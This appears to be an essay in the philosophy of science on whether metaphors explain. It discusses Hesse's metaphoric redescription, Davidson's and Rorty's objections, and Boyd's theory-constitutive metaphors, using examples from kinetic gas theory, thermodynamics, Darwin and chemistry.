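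If observation and theory share one language, a new theory can also change the meaning of the words scientists use for their observations. Hesse includes in a word's meaning what it refers to, how people use it, and the ideas a community associates with the thing. On this broad definition, "temperature" changed meaning as soon as physicists began to think of it in terms of particles in motion.

The change in what "temperature" means sometimes affects what people say about the world, though a critic may object that people went on reading thermometers just as before. Three hundred kilometres above the earth, the few gas particles move so fast that physicists put the temperature at around 1,000 K. An ordinary thermometer in the shade there would read far below freezing, because too few particles hit it to replace the heat it radiates away. Someone who uses "temperature" to mean what a thermometer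 shows will call this gas cold, whereas a physicist will call it hot.

Hesse used the change in meaning to answer philosophers such as Colin Turbayne, who held that scientists turn a metaphor into a myth if they identify its target with its source. On this view, a gas cannot really be a swarm of balls, because the two are different things. Hesse agreed that it is not one in the ordinary sense, but a metaphor uses words in a changed sense, and in that sense the statement may be true of the gas. She added that "heat is a fluid" turned out to be false, which could not have happened if such statements had no meaning.

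Hesse held that source and target interact and that a scientific model can be true of its target, so she gave up the assumption that observation words have fixed meanings. If the particle model is true of gases, for example, and accepting it changes the meaning of "temperature" and "pressure", then those words have not kept the same meaning throughout. Those who insist that they have must deny at least one of Hesse's two claims, and she observed that they usually deny both.

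### Predictions in new terms

Hempel and Oppenheim required that an explanation could have served as a prediction. Hesse pointed out that people mean several things by "prediction". In the weakest sense, a law predicts further instances of itself, as when a chemist uses the gas law to predict how the next flask of oxygen will behave. A theory may also yield further laws about quantities that it already covers. Hesse's example is calculating the orbit of a satellite from the theory of gravitation. In the strong sense, scientists extend a theory to things that its observation vocabulary did not cover before, as when they used the theory of gravitation to predict that light bends.

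Hesse argued that the deductive model cannot account for strong predictions. To make such a prediction about light, a physicist needs a new correspondence rule connecting the theory to light, but the theory's laws and existing rules do not supply one. Nothing in the deductive model makes one such rule more reasonable than another. By contrast, someone who redescribes a thing in the vocabulary of a metaphor's source already has other words from that vocabulary to try on it, along with the connections between them.

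The viscosity of gases illustrates this. Viscosity is the drag that a fluid exerts when one layer of it slides past another, and the gas law does not mention it. If a gas consists of particles, those that wander from a fast layer into a slow one speed the slow layer up, and those that wander the other way slow the fast one down. The drag, η, depends on how many particles there are to carry momentum, how fast they move and how far they go between collisions:

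η ≈ ⅓ (Nm/V) v̄ λ

Here v̄ is the average speed and λ is the average distance between collisions. Doubling the number of particles in the container doubles the number that carry momentum across, but each goes only half as far before it hits another. These effects cancel, so a gas should drag on a moving object just as strongly at half an atmosphere as at a full one.

In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell used the particle picture to derive that, at a fixed temperature, a gas's viscous drag does not depend on its pressure. This surprised him, since one would expect a thinner gas to drag less. A few years later he and his wife Katherine measured how quickly air slowed a set of swinging glass discs and found that the drag stayed nearly the same over a wide range of pressures. As Hesse would expect, the particle picture led him to connect the gas law with drag, which the law had never covered.

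Hempel could reply that Maxwell simply deduced the result, because viscosity involves forces and speeds, and Newton's laws apply to those without any new metaphor. This is a fair point about viscosity, but only because Maxwell had already accepted that gases consist of particles with the mechanical properties of balls. Hesse adds a reason why Maxwell found it worth asking how the particles carry momentum.

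Such predictions can fail, and Hesse counted this as a risk of every explanation. Maxwell also calculated how much heat a gas should absorb if its particles were hard, rough balls that can spin. The ratio of the heat needed to warm it at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume should be 1.33, but the measured ratio for air was about 1.41. Maxwell thought this mismatch overturned the whole hypothesis. Physicists still kept the idea that gases are made of particles, but they could not explain until quantum theory why air molecules do not take up energy as spinning balls would.

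Hesse ended the paper by saying that strong predictions are rational even when they prove false, because rationality is the "continuous adaptation of our language to our continually expanding world". Metaphor is one of the main ways people adapt it. Ricoeur takes from Hesse and Black the view that discovery has its own logic, with rules that are neither deductive nor a matter of individual psychology. Hesse's remark explains why scientists may reasonably extend a vocabulary, but it does not show that such rules exist, and it offers little help in choosing which of the vocabulary's many implications to test first. Maxwell, for example, could not have known in advance that his mechanical picture of gases would succeed for viscosity and fail for heat.

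### Scientific and poetic metaphors

A metaphor used to explain a gas must meet stricter standards than one in a poem. Hesse says that a good poetic metaphor is usually striking at first, and that readers enjoy it immediately, without analyzing it pedantically. The poet may follow it at once with another that contradicts it, such as calling a lover a rose and then a melody, and the contradiction may be part of the effect.

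Scientists may find a new model surprising, but they do not adopt it for that reason. They develop it as fully as they can, often quantitatively, and apply it to new observations. They expect its parts to fit together logically and causally. If two models of the same thing are inconsistent, scientists try to reconcile them or reject one. Hesse makes an exception for quantum physics, where the complementarity interpretation lets physicists use both wave and particle descriptions. She suggests that scientists are looking for a perfect metaphor, perhaps one they can never find, while writers often make theirs imperfect on purpose.

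Hesse contrasts poetic and scientific metaphors, whereas Veit (2021) defends a "Continuity Thesis" about metaphors in the arts and the sciences. Hesse's contrast leaves some room for this thesis, because nearly all the differences she lists concern how people use a metaphor. A poet can develop an image very consistently, and physicists have sometimes worked for years with pictures they knew to be incompatible.

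Hesse insisted that literary metaphors and scientific models are both public. Calling a lorry a trumpet fails as a metaphor because it communicates almost nothing. If a speaker calls a man a shadow in the desert, meaning that he gives shelter, a listener may think he is gloomy. Scientific models are open to the same kind of misunderstanding and criticism. Other scientists see implications in a model that its inventor never thought of, and they may reject a theory because one of those implications is false. Hesse used this against the view that models are private aids to thought. If they were, nobody else could find fault with a theory by working out its model's implications. The argument is good, but it does not settle whether the shared model is part of the explanation or a means of finding one.

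### Could physicists drop the metaphor?

The main reply open to Hempel's supporters is that the explanation seems to lie in the mathematics, and the metaphor only helped people to find it. Once a physicist has the van der Waals equation, she can calculate the pressure of carbon dioxide without thinking of its molecules as balls, just as an engineer can use Ohm's law without thinking of current as water in pipes.

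But the equation alone doesn't explain why the pressure is what it is. The Redlich–Kwong equation of 1949, which also has two adjustable constants, gives 22.1 bar for the carbon dioxide in the litre flask, closer to the true value than van der Waals's 22.4. Redlich and Kwong arrived at its form largely by looking for a good fit to data. Van der Waals's equation is less accurate here, but it does more to explain why a real gas departs from the ideal law, because each of its corrections corresponds to something the particles do.

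The particle picture also connects otherwise unrelated numbers. If b is four times the volume of the molecules in a mole, then a molecule of carbon dioxide is about 0.32 nanometres across. The measured viscosity of the gas gives a diameter of about 0.45 nanometres if one again treats the molecules as hard balls. The two estimates differ, as one might expect for a molecule shaped more like a rod than a ball, but they have the same order of magnitude. Someone who treated b as just a number in a formula would have no reason to compare them.

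So the mathematics is not enough, and the physicist also needs the claim that gases consist of particles. Hempel would agree, since he thought the kinetic theory makes a literal claim about molecules that evidence can support or refute. But he would deny that the claim is a metaphor, and this objection is harder for Hesse to answer. She holds that a statement is a metaphor only if it would be false or absurd when taken literally, and she says that gases are not collections of massive particles in the ordinary sense. But a chemistry teacher who says today that air consists of molecules is speaking literally.

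Hesse has a partial answer, since she held that expressions can move from metaphorical to literal use and back. Physicists had to stretch the word "particle" before it fitted a molecule, which has no hard surface and is mostly cloud-like electrons around a few nuclei. On this view, the teacher can speak literally now because earlier scientists spoke metaphorically. But the explanation still works now that its words are literal. If it works equally well, then the redescription explains the gas, and the metaphor explains how scientists came to have the words. Much of Hempel's claim about finished theories therefore survives. Hesse's case is strongest for theories still under construction, such as Maxwell's in 1860, when nobody could have said in literal terms how far gas particles were like balls.

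### Later developments of the view

Bradie accepted the wider claim and argued that metaphors are central to scientific explanation. He combined Black's and Hesse's accounts with the work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian who held that scientists change their concepts in scientific revolutions. He also discussed Darwin's theory of evolution.

Darwin's theory of natural selection fits Hesse's scheme in several ways. Pigeon breeders choose which birds to mate, and over generations this produces very different breeds. Darwin redescribed what happens in the wild as selection too. The word carried over the breeders' knowledge that small inherited differences add up, and it suppressed the fact that wild animals have no breeder. When critics complained that nature cannot choose anything, Darwin conceded that the term is literally false and compared it to chemists' talk of affinities between elements.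 Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at the theory independently, urged him to use Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" instead. Darwin added it to later editions of the *Origin* but kept his own term.

A modern geneticist could now make the same case against the metaphor as with gases. One equation covers both the breeder's birds and the wild ones:

R = h²S

S is the difference between the parents' average and the whole population's average, h² is the share of variation that offspring inherit, and R is the change in the next generation. If the birds that breed have beaks 2 millimetres longer than average and h² is 0.5, their offspring will have beaks 1 millimetre longer than average. The equation is the same whether a person or a drought determined which birds bred. But Darwin had no such equation or satisfactory theory of inheritance, so much of his explanation relied on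 the comparison with breeding. "Selection" has since become a technical term that biologists use literally, as "particle" did in physics.

Rentetzi argued in 2005 that Hesse's account can overcome criticisms of Bas van Fraassen's theory of explanation. Van Fraassen held that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the context settles what the question asks and which facts are relevant to it. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam ate it rather than Eve, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on relevance. On this theory, an astrologer could explain a man's death by the positions of the planets at his birth, simply by counting those positions as relevant.

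Hesse's conditions do set some limits. She would require an astrologer to offer a new description of human lives with implications that others could work out and test, and to give up the description if it failed the tests. But these conditions don't define explanation by form alone, because they depend on what a scientific community finds acceptable as well as on logic. Rentetzi saw that dependence as an advantage, and hoped it would bring philosophers of science into conversation with people who study science as a social activity, including those who study gender in science. She cites an essay by the anthropologist Emily Martin on textbooks that described the egg as passive and the sperm as its active pursuer. Martin pointed to research showing that the egg's surface binds the sperm, whose forward push is weak, and found that biologists still tended to write about the results in the old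 terms.

Nersessian (2015), in *The cognitive work of metaphor and analogy in scientific practice*, extends Hesse's ideas from scientific language to the models that scientists build and use. She argues from historical cases and observation of working scientists that scientists group things by family resemblance, a notion Hesse took from Ludwig Wittgenstein. The members of a family may share no single feature, yet each resembles some of the others. Family resemblance suits models in which scientists keep some features of the source and replace others as they go, as van der Waals did when he made the billiard balls attract one another.

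## Can a metaphor state a truth, or does it only prompt new thoughts?

Hesse's view of explanation assumes that scientists can use a metaphor to make a claim about the world. Hempel and Oppenheim required the statements in an explanation to be true. If a physicist who calls a gas a swarm of tiny balls says only what those words ordinarily mean, her statement is false, because a gas does not contain tiny balls. Under their requirement, the statement cannot be part of an explanation, even if it helped her find one.

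In *What Metaphors Mean*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1978) held that all metaphors mean what their words mean "in their most literal interpretation", and nothing more. He considered metaphors legitimate in science, philosophy and law, and thought they accomplish even more than Black had said, but he denied that they do so by having a second meaning.

### Davidson's case against metaphorical meaning

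A metaphor depends on the ordinary meanings of its words. One of Davidson's examples is the line in Genesis where the Spirit of God moves upon "the face of the waters". If "face" had an extended meaning that covered waters as well as people, waters would literally have faces and there would be no metaphor left. Unlike a pun, a metaphor also doesn't have to be read in two senses. When Shakespeare's Nestor tells Cressida that "our general doth salute you with a kiss", the audience has to understand "our general" as both the commander and everyone in general.

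Davidson also argues from dead metaphors, which have become ordinary vocabulary, that live metaphors have no second meaning. Bottles now literally have mouths. When people first said so, their hearers noticed a likeness between a bottle's opening and an animal's, but now there is nothing left to notice. If a live metaphor had a second meaning, the dead one should preserve it. But "He was burned up" now means only that he was very angry, whereas people who heard it as a live metaphor would have pictured smoke coming out of his ears. This argument is not conclusive, because a phrase can also lose part of its meaning as it becomes an idiom.

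Davidson also thought that metaphorical meanings explain nothing. Saying a metaphor works because it has a metaphorical meaning is like saying a pill puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power". Literal meanings do explain something, because we can know what a word means before anyone uses it on a particular occasion.

Davidson and Black agreed that nobody can fully paraphrase a good metaphor. Costello (1995), in *Explaining metaphor*, sorts theories by whether they say metaphors can be translated into literal words and whether they say metaphors have cognitive content, meaning something that can be true or false. Black denied that metaphors can be translated but accepted that they have cognitive content, while Davidson denied both. Davidson thought Black's position was unstable because plain prose is for expressing contents that can be true or false, so a skilled enough writer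 should be able to come as close to the metaphor's content as she likes.

According to Davidson, paraphrases never end because they describe what the metaphor makes us notice, which has no limit. Much of what we notice is not a fact. The same drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit, and a person told "It's a duck" may come to see it as one, but no statement expresses what she then sees. Davidson writes, "Seeing as is not seeing that." A metaphor, like a picture or a bump on the head, can make us appreciate a fact without stating it. Heise, in *Language's Dreamwork Reconsidered*, connects the two halves of this view through Davidson's assumption that metaphors cause their distinctive effects.

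Davidson allowed that the thoughts a metaphor inspires may be true or false. On his view, the picture of flying balls led physicists to the kinetic theory, but the theory consists of the literal statements they then made. This fits Hempel's position on finished theories, although Davidson gave metaphor a larger role in reaching them than Carnap did.

### Black's reply and what speakers claim

In his reply to Davidson, Black (1979) remarked that children seem to learn to use metaphors as they learn to talk, yet we still find it hard to explain what we do when we grasp one. He complained that Davidson was "fixated" on the explanatory power of standard sense and gave "no insight into how metaphors work" (quoted in Rorty and Hesse, *Unfamiliar Noises*, 1987).

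Black's best evidence that a metaphor can make a claim was the first sentence of Davidson's own paper, "Metaphor is the dreamwork of language". Taken literally it is false, but Black pointed out that it expresses a distinctive view of metaphor, which a reader could understand or misunderstand. Davidson could reply that the metaphor only introduced this view, and that he stated it literally in the rest of his opening paragraph, where he says that interpreting a metaphor takes imagination, follows no rules and reveals as much about the interpreter as about the author. But many people use metaphors without adding a literal explanation, and their hearers still take them to have claimed something.

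This is easier to understand if we separate what words mean from what a speaker means by them, as the philosopher Paul Grice does in an account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If someone tells you "You're the cream in my coffee", you know she can't mean it literally. You look for something she could sensibly mean, perhaps that she can no longer do without you, and you take her to be vouching for that. The words keep their ordinary meanings, as Davidson argued, but the speaker has still made a claim.

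Davidson rejected this option too, since he wrote that someone who makes a metaphor says nothing beyond its literal meaning. Camp (2013), in *Metaphor and Varieties of Meaning*, finds two arguments behind this denial. The first is that a metaphor's effects are the wrong kind of thing to count as meaning, because seeing one thing as another is not believing that something is so. The second is that these effects arise in the wrong way, because the metaphor prompts them without giving the hearer a reason.

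Camp accepts that metaphors make people see one thing as another, but she argues that speakers also use them to make claims. If someone says "Sam is a bulldozer" when a department is choosing its next chair, the speaker has claimed, roughly, that Sam is forceful, determined and not very considerate, and a colleague can reply that this is wrong. Camp also points out that a hearer can misinterpret a metaphor. Someone who takes Romeo's "Juliet is the sun" as he would take the same remark about Louis XIV has missed what Romeo meant. This is a good reply to Davidson's comparison of a metaphor to a bump on the head, since a bump has no meaning to misinterpret.

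By 1986 Davidson seems to have changed his view. In "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" he remarked that a person who uses irony or metaphor has "said something true by using a sentence that is false", which Camp takes as a dramatic change from the earlier paper. For science, this later view is enough to support part of Hesse's position. When Maxwell described a gas as a crowd of particles, he committed himself to claims that other people could test. But the later view does not support her further idea that the words themselves change their meaning.

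### Rorty on birdsong and metaphor

The American philosopher Richard Rorty defended Davidson's 1978 view in his exchange with Hesse. He agreed with her that science cannot progress without metaphors, but he thought she was wrong to praise them as cognitive, as if only what conveys knowledge could be important.

Rorty relied on the difference between a cause of a belief and a reason for it. A strange call in the forest may cause you to believe that an unknown bird is nearby, and the platypus led naturalists to revise their theories when they first came across it, but neither the call nor the animal asserts anything. Rorty thought live metaphors also cause beliefs without giving reasons for them, so offering one in support of a belief is like holding up a photograph and asking "Now do you believe?"

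He arranged such "unfamiliar noises" along a spectrum:

| Kind of noise | Rorty's example | What happens as people get used to it |
|---|---|---|
| A natural sound | The first time anyone hears the call of a quetzal, a bird of Central America | People learn that it indicates a quetzal, but it never becomes a statement |
| A poetic phrase | Yeats's "that dolphin-torn, that gong-tormented sea" | It stays with readers and may affect their lives, but it does not express a belief |
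| A metaphor | "Man is a wolf" | People repeat it, begin to use it in arguments, and end up with a literal statement |
| A paradox | "The earth whirls round the sun" | People first argue for it, then argue from it, and finally find it obvious |

Rorty calls an utterance a paradox if the first person to say it can offer arguments for it, and a metaphor if not, though he sees no sharp line between the two. Either can begin as a cause of beliefs and later become a reason for them. On his account, this happens because people find a regular use for the words, not because they uncover a meaning the words had all along. Nobody can tell in advance which metaphors will get such a use, so he thought that asking how metaphors work is like asking how genius works.

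Rorty's test gives an odd result for Darwin's "natural selection." Darwin conceded that the term is literally false, so it should count as a metaphor, but he had a whole book of arguments for what he meant by it, which makes it a paradox from the start by Rorty's test. Rorty could accept this, since he says that the sorting is rough. But then his claim that live metaphors give no reasons applies mainly to poems and casual remarks, and much less to the cases that interested Hesse, in which scientists work out a comparison and argue from it.

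A comparison can give a reason to believe a claim before anyone has tested it directly. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, gives the example of Joseph Priestley, who in the 1760s considered why there is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere. Similarly, a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no net gravitational pull on anything inside it. A narrow double cone with its point at the object meets the shell in two opposite directions. If the far side is three times as distant as the near side, the cone covers nine times as much of it, but under an inverse-square law each bit of the far side pulls only a ninth as hard, so the two pulls cancel. Priestley inferred that electrical force also falls with the square of the distance, and Coulomb's measurements later supported him.

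Rorty could reply that Priestley argued from an explicit analogy, not a metaphor. Bartha draws a similar distinction between analogies, which list definite similarities, and metaphors, which convey them in an open-ended way. So the example shows that a comparison can justify a hypothesis once somebody has said how the two things are alike, but not that a metaphor can do so before then.

### Hesse's answer

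Hesse called her half of the exchange "Tropical Talk", a pun on "trope", a figure of speech. Rorty had borrowed an image from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who described science as a space cleared in a tropical jungle of metaphor. Hesse asked what entitles anyone to think that only the cleared space contains knowledge.

She considers and rejects several possible grounds for this privilege. One is that speakers of all languages share simple observations that they can translate into one another's words. She asks us to imagine people who say "Here comes the lion" when no lion is near but they feel a kind of social menace that outsiders cannot identify. For them the sentence may be a plain report, and we cannot dismiss it as easily as we could dismiss "No lions here" when a lion is bounding towards us.

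Another argument is that science is converging on a single true description of the world. Hesse replied that philosophers still dispute this, and that even if it were so, there would be true ways of talking about reality outside natural science. The last argument is that philosophers need literal truth as a basis for their theories of translation and logic. She answered that this shows only how much work they would have to do without that basis.

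Hesse then turned to the schemes that science contains besides observations. By schemes she meant fundamental models and ways of classifying things, such as the idea that nature is a mechanism. Two schemes may fit all the present evidence equally well, but scientists can still choose between them later, because each has further implications, usually probable or analogical rather than strictly deductive, and some of these will fail. She concluded that schemes have the same standing as theories, in that they can express knowledge and evidence can count against them. If so, there is no reason to deny this standing to metaphors, which she thought structure our descriptions in the same way.

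The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Maxwell could tell that his model was wrong about how gases take up heat because it predicted a number that he could compare with measurements. But the model predicted that number only because he had specified that the balls were hard and rough. A follower of Davidson would say that experiments test these literal specifications, and that the metaphor only prompted them. Hesse would answer that Maxwell was applying words such as "hard" and "rough" to things that nobody had touched, so the words could not have had just their ordinary meaning.

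Rorty suspected that his opponents wanted to find hidden meanings behind the words, but Hesse denied this. She said that literal words and metaphors have no hidden meanings, only regular uses and connections with other words, though those of metaphors are less exact. People respond sensibly to figures of speech all the time. She admitted that a full theory of how they do so might look like "a blank cheque on the future", but she did not think a philosophical principle should rest on the assumption that nobody could ever write one.

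### Language as a network

Hesse's answer relied on the network model, an account of language she had developed in the 1970s. Children learn from examples how to use a predicate, an expression that applies to things, such as "is a fish". They then apply it to whatever seems similar enough to them. Things in the world are not already sorted into classes of identical instances, so people have to judge each new case. They do this in light of their other beliefs, which connect the predicate to many other predicates.

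Reclassifying one animal can change what several words mean. Someone who learns "fish" from trout and herring may well call a whale a fish. But she also believes that fish have gills, and that animals which suckle their young belong with cows and dogs. To keep these beliefs, she has to classify the whale as a mammal. "Mammal" now covers an animal with no legs and hardly any hair, and having fins is no longer a sure sign of being a fish. Hesse held that, in principle, using a predicate in a new situation slightly shifts the meaning of every other word in the language.

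She compared these shifts to gravity, where the movement of one distant particle very slightly alters the pull on all the others. Rorty replied that physicists ignore disturbances too small to notice, and that a theory of meaning should do the same. That advice is sensible for most everyday uses but less helpful when a shift is large, as it was for "temperature" once physicists explained heat by the motion of particles.

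On the network model, a metaphor extends what people do whenever they recognise something as another instance of a kind. Hesse expressed this by saying that, in a carefully specified sense, "all language is metaphorical". Calling a gas a swarm of particles differs from calling a new trout a fish in that the likeness is unfamiliar and the speaker is in effect recommending a change in how people classify things.

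### Does the claim become trivial?

If all language is metaphorical, then every explanation is a metaphoric redescription simply because it uses general words. Even the explanation of the black crow, which Hesse had treated as free of metaphor, would be one. Hempel could accept this thesis without changing his own account.

Hesse's defence is her pragmatic distinction between literal and metaphorical language. In her reply to Rorty, she calls words literal when they are familiar, easy to learn and applied to things people can observe. Science and logic need literal words because an argument goes wrong if a technical term changes meaning halfway through.

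Given this distinction, the thesis is that theoretical explanations stretch familiar words and change how people classify things. This claim is not trivial, and it has exceptions. In Hempel and Oppenheim's explanation of the thermometer, "glass", "heat" and "expand" all keep their usual meanings. The kinetic theory of gases did stretch words. The drawback is that being metaphorical becomes a matter of degree, and the degree changes with time. Hesse can no longer say simply that a metaphor is literally false, because she now denies that there is an ideal literal sense. She has to say that it is false by the classification a community currently uses.

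Bartha thinks that the network model also did serious damage to Hesse's plans for a logic of science. He explains this with two kinds of special case that mathematicians use. In a leading special case, the method that solves the special case also solves the general one. Suppose, for example, that a flat shape of area A is tilted at an angle α to the floor, and we want the area of its shadow when the light comes from directly overhead. For a rectangle with one side parallel to the floor, the tilt shortens only the other side, so

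shadow area = A cos α

We can cut such a rectangle into right-angled triangles and build any polygon out of triangles, so the same formula holds for every polygon. In a limiting special case, by contrast, we need outside ideas to solve the general problem, and we then apply them to the special one.

According to Bartha, science was a leading case for Hesse in 1966 when she asked what makes an argument from analogy good. She drew her conditions for a good argument from scientific examples and hoped they might extend further. When she asked how metaphors get their meaning, however, science was a limiting case, because she took her answer from Black's work on ordinary language. Her work gradually shifted to the question of meaning. By the 1980s she treated literal language as a limiting case of metaphor, and her conditions for good arguments from analogy had dropped out of her work.

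Bartha's explanation is that logic needs stable meanings, which the network model lacks. Hesse saw the problem, and in 1975 she assumed that words keep their meanings for at least the length of a single inference, since otherwise nobody could argue. For example, "particle" must mean the same at every step in deriving the gas law from the motion of particles. Bartha thinks a scientific community needs more stability than this. He suggests that Hesse overlooked what Kuhn called normal science, the long periods in which scientists share methods and fairly stable concepts. He argues that within such periods one can still say what makes an analogy good.

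This also leaves more room for Hempel's deductive account of explanation than Hesse's slogan suggests. Scientists can deduce one statement from another while the meanings of their terms stay fixed, and metaphors matter most when those meanings are changing.

### From prompt to claim

The two sides can be combined by treating a metaphor as a prompt that later becomes a literal claim. Rorty's account of how metaphors die already describes this change. Costello suggests that different kinds of metaphor may be stages in a single process of innovation, conflict and change in language. Hesse would add that the period between prompt and literal claim is more than a brief disturbance, because science may always be in transition from one theory to another.

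The history of heat engines shows what can happen at that stage. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot compared heat driving an engine to water driving a mill wheel. He treated heat as a fluid, caloric, and thought it does work by passing from a hotter body to a colder one, as water does by falling from a higher level to a lower one. He also assumed that no heat disappears in the engine, just as no water disappears at the wheel. From this assumption and the impossibility of perpetual motion, he argued that the most work one can get from a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies.

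His conclusion was right and his assumption was wrong. Physicists later found that an engine turns some of the heat into work, and that the largest fraction it can turn is

1 − T₂/T₁

where T₁ is the absolute temperature of the hot body and T₂ that of the cold one. An engine working between 400 K and 300 K can convert at most a quarter of the heat it takes in. From 100 joules it gets no more than 25 joules of work, and the other 75 pass to the cold body.

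Davidson's view fits the explanation engineers give today, which uses this formula and does not need the mill wheel. They still say that heat flows, but as a dead metaphor for a measurable transfer of energy. Hesse's view fits Carnot better. The comparison with water not only set him thinking but also supplied a premise in his argument, and his successors could discover that the premise was false. Rorty would say that by then Carnot was using "heat is a fluid" as an ordinary literal hypothesis. But neither Carnot nor anyone else in 1824 could have said in other words what he was talking about. Boyd, a realist about science, thought that people in this position can still refer to something real.

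## What are Boyd's theory-constitutive metaphors?

Carnot had no literal way to say what he thought heat was, and physicists later decided he was wrong to call it a fluid. Boyd was interested in scientists who also lack literal terms for their ideas but have made a better guess. His essay "Metaphor and Theory Change" appeared in 1979 in *Metaphor and Thought*, a collection edited by the psychologist Andrew Ortony and republished in 1993.

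Boyd mainly takes from Black's interaction view the claim that a metaphor can succeed without conveying any definite likeness that speaker and hearer both have in mind. Black had made an exception for words borrowed to fill a gap in the language, such as "orange", which are not open-ended because people can point to what they mean. Boyd thought that some metaphors in science both fill a gap and are open-ended. Di Filippo and Ponisio (2015) explain in *Expresiones metafóricas en ciencia* that scientists use such metaphors to introduce terms where they had none before, even though they cannot say exactly which likenesses matter.

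### Teaching a theory and stating one

Boyd did not think that all scientific metaphors are like this. Some only help to teach a theory that experts can already state in other words. His examples include the "wormholes" of general relativity and the "cloud" of electrons around an atomic nucleus. For a hydrogen atom in its lowest energy state, quantum mechanics gives the probability density of finding the electron at a distance r from the nucleus:

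ρ(r) = e^(−2r/a) / (πa³)

Here a is about 0.053 nanometres, and the formula gives the electron a 32 per cent chance of being within a of the nucleus. The word "cloud" adds nothing to the formula, and it misleads students who imagine a mist of many droplets, because hydrogen has only one electron.

A theory-constitutive metaphor states part of a theory for which nobody yet has a literal wording. Boyd took his main examples from the cognitive psychology of the 1970s, whose researchers described the mind in words from computing. Among the claims they made or argued about were these:

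- Thought is information processing, and the brain is a kind of computer.
- Some abilities are "preprogrammed" rather than learned.
- The brain carries out its computations in an internal language of its own.
- People "encode" some information in memory by labelling it, and "store" other information as images.
- Children remember more as they grow because their storage capacity increases, or because they acquire better procedures for retrieving what they have stored.

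These claims are hard to restate without the borrowed words. A psychologist who wanted to avoid "encode" could say that an experience causes a lasting change in the brain, but a concussion does that too. To exclude the concussion, she would have to add that the change preserves something about the experience for later use, and then explain "preserves".

Hempel could call the water-pipe analogy inessential because physicists already had the laws of electric current, but psychologists had no independent statement of the laws of memory.

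Whether a metaphor belongs to a theory or only helps to teach it depends on what experts can say at the time. Boyd counts the description of the atom as a miniature solar system among the teaching metaphors, while Black had treated it as part of how physicists thought. Both can be right, because Bohr was working in 1913, more than a decade before quantum mechanics gave physicists a better description.

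Boyd's examples from psychology are open to dispute for a similar reason. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn held that the mind literally computes. Alan Turing had defined computation in 1936 by analysing what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper, so his definition covered people from the start. This is a serious objection to calling "the brain is a computer" a metaphor, but a weaker one in the case of "memory store", for which no such definition existed.

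### Open-endedness in literature and in science

Readers of poetry also go on finding new implications in a good metaphor. Boyd thought theory-constitutive metaphors differ from literary ones in where these implications come from. To understand why Romeo calls Juliet the sun, an audience relies on what everyone knows, such as that the sun is bright and that the day begins when it rises. Astronomers have since learned that the sun turns about 600 million tonnes of hydrogen into helium every second, but this adds nothing to what Romeo meant.

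Later discoveries about computers matter to psychologists who call the brain a computer. Early electronic computers carried out one instruction at a time, and researchers who modelled thought on them tended to look for a series of steps. When engineers built machines that do many things at once, the comparison gained implications that its first users had not intended. The source of a theory-constitutive metaphor therefore includes features that even experts on the source have yet to discover. Boyd called this inductive open-endedness. In a passage quoted by Cummiskey, he says that the function of these metaphors is "to put us on the track of those respects of similarity or analogy".

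Boyd also argues that a literary metaphor belongs to a particular author and work, and becomes a cliché if many other writers borrow it, whereas a theory-constitutive metaphor belongs to a research community. Hundreds of psychologists could write about information processing without making the metaphor a cliché, because each could use it to try to find out something new.

Literary and scientific metaphors also differ in explication, the work of stating literally how the source and target are alike. Critics may explicate a poem's metaphor, but the poem is no worse if they never finish. In science, explication is part of the researchers' job. They test one supposed likeness after another, keep those that hold and drop the rest. This is the practical reason it matters to Boyd that the metaphor is public, as Hesse had also insisted.

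According to Di Filippo and Ponisio, Boyd argued that many ordinary theoretical terms are just as open-ended as metaphors, and that precise language in science results from precise methods. He was replying to Black, who had said that metaphors lack the precision of scientific statements. The word "gene" supports Boyd. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced it in 1909 and deliberately left open what genes consist of. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant worked out the order of six genes along a fruit fly's chromosome by counting how often offspring inherited them together. He could do this because his breeding experiments were careful, although biologists did not learn the structure of DNA until forty years later.

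### Referring to something before anyone can define it

If metaphors like these state truths, their terms must refer to something. Many empiricist philosophers would have denied that such terms can refer. On their view, a word refers to whatever fits the definition its users attach to it, so a word without a definition refers to nothing.

*Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd, 1991) traces the trouble with this view to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. Locke held that nature makes things similar and different but people decide how to sort them into kinds. Boyd points out that if the sorting were arbitrary, nobody could learn about a kind by examining samples of it.

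To make reliable predictions, scientists have to adjust their categories to fit the causes at work. Boyd calls this the "accommodation of language to the causal structure of the world". For example, people have used the word "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite, which is about 3.3 times as dense as water, and nephrite, which is only about 3.0 times as dense. Suppose that a dealer measures the density of fifty pieces of jade and gets about 3.3 times that of water each time. She can expect the same of the next piece only if its inner structure is similar, and it may be nephrite.

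In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam offered another account of reference, the causal theory. In its simplest version, somebody once pointed to a sample and named it "water", and the word has since referred to whatever has the same underlying nature as that sample. People could therefore talk about water for thousands of years without knowing that it is H₂O. This version helps explain how "water" refers, but not how "encoding" does, because nobody can point to a sample of encoding.

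Boyd kept the idea that causes connect words to things, but put less weight on the original naming. For him, a term's reference depends on whether its continuing use gives people what he calls epistemic access to a kind, meaning a way of finding out about it. Roughly, a term refers to a kind if the ways people use it, including their tests, instruments and arguments, tend over time to make what they say with it true of that kind.

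The history of the word "acid" illustrates this. Eighteenth-century chemists identified acids by their sour taste and by how they changed the colour of plant dyes. Antoine Lavoisier thought that all acids contain oxygen, and he named the element after this belief. In 1810 Humphry Davy showed that the substance we now call hydrochloric acid contains none. If "acid" had meant "a compound that contains oxygen", chemists should have concluded that hydrochloric acid is not an acid. Instead they concluded that Lavoisier was wrong about acids. The taste and dye tests had let them identify acids even though their definition was false.

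Epistemic access is also social, since most people who talk about acids could not test for one and rely on others who can. Boyd therefore holds that what a general term refers to depends on its role in "socially coordinated inquiry". Di Filippo and Ponisio add that he wanted epistemic access to unify older accounts of reference, because pointing at a thing, defining it and naming it are all ways to begin learning about it.

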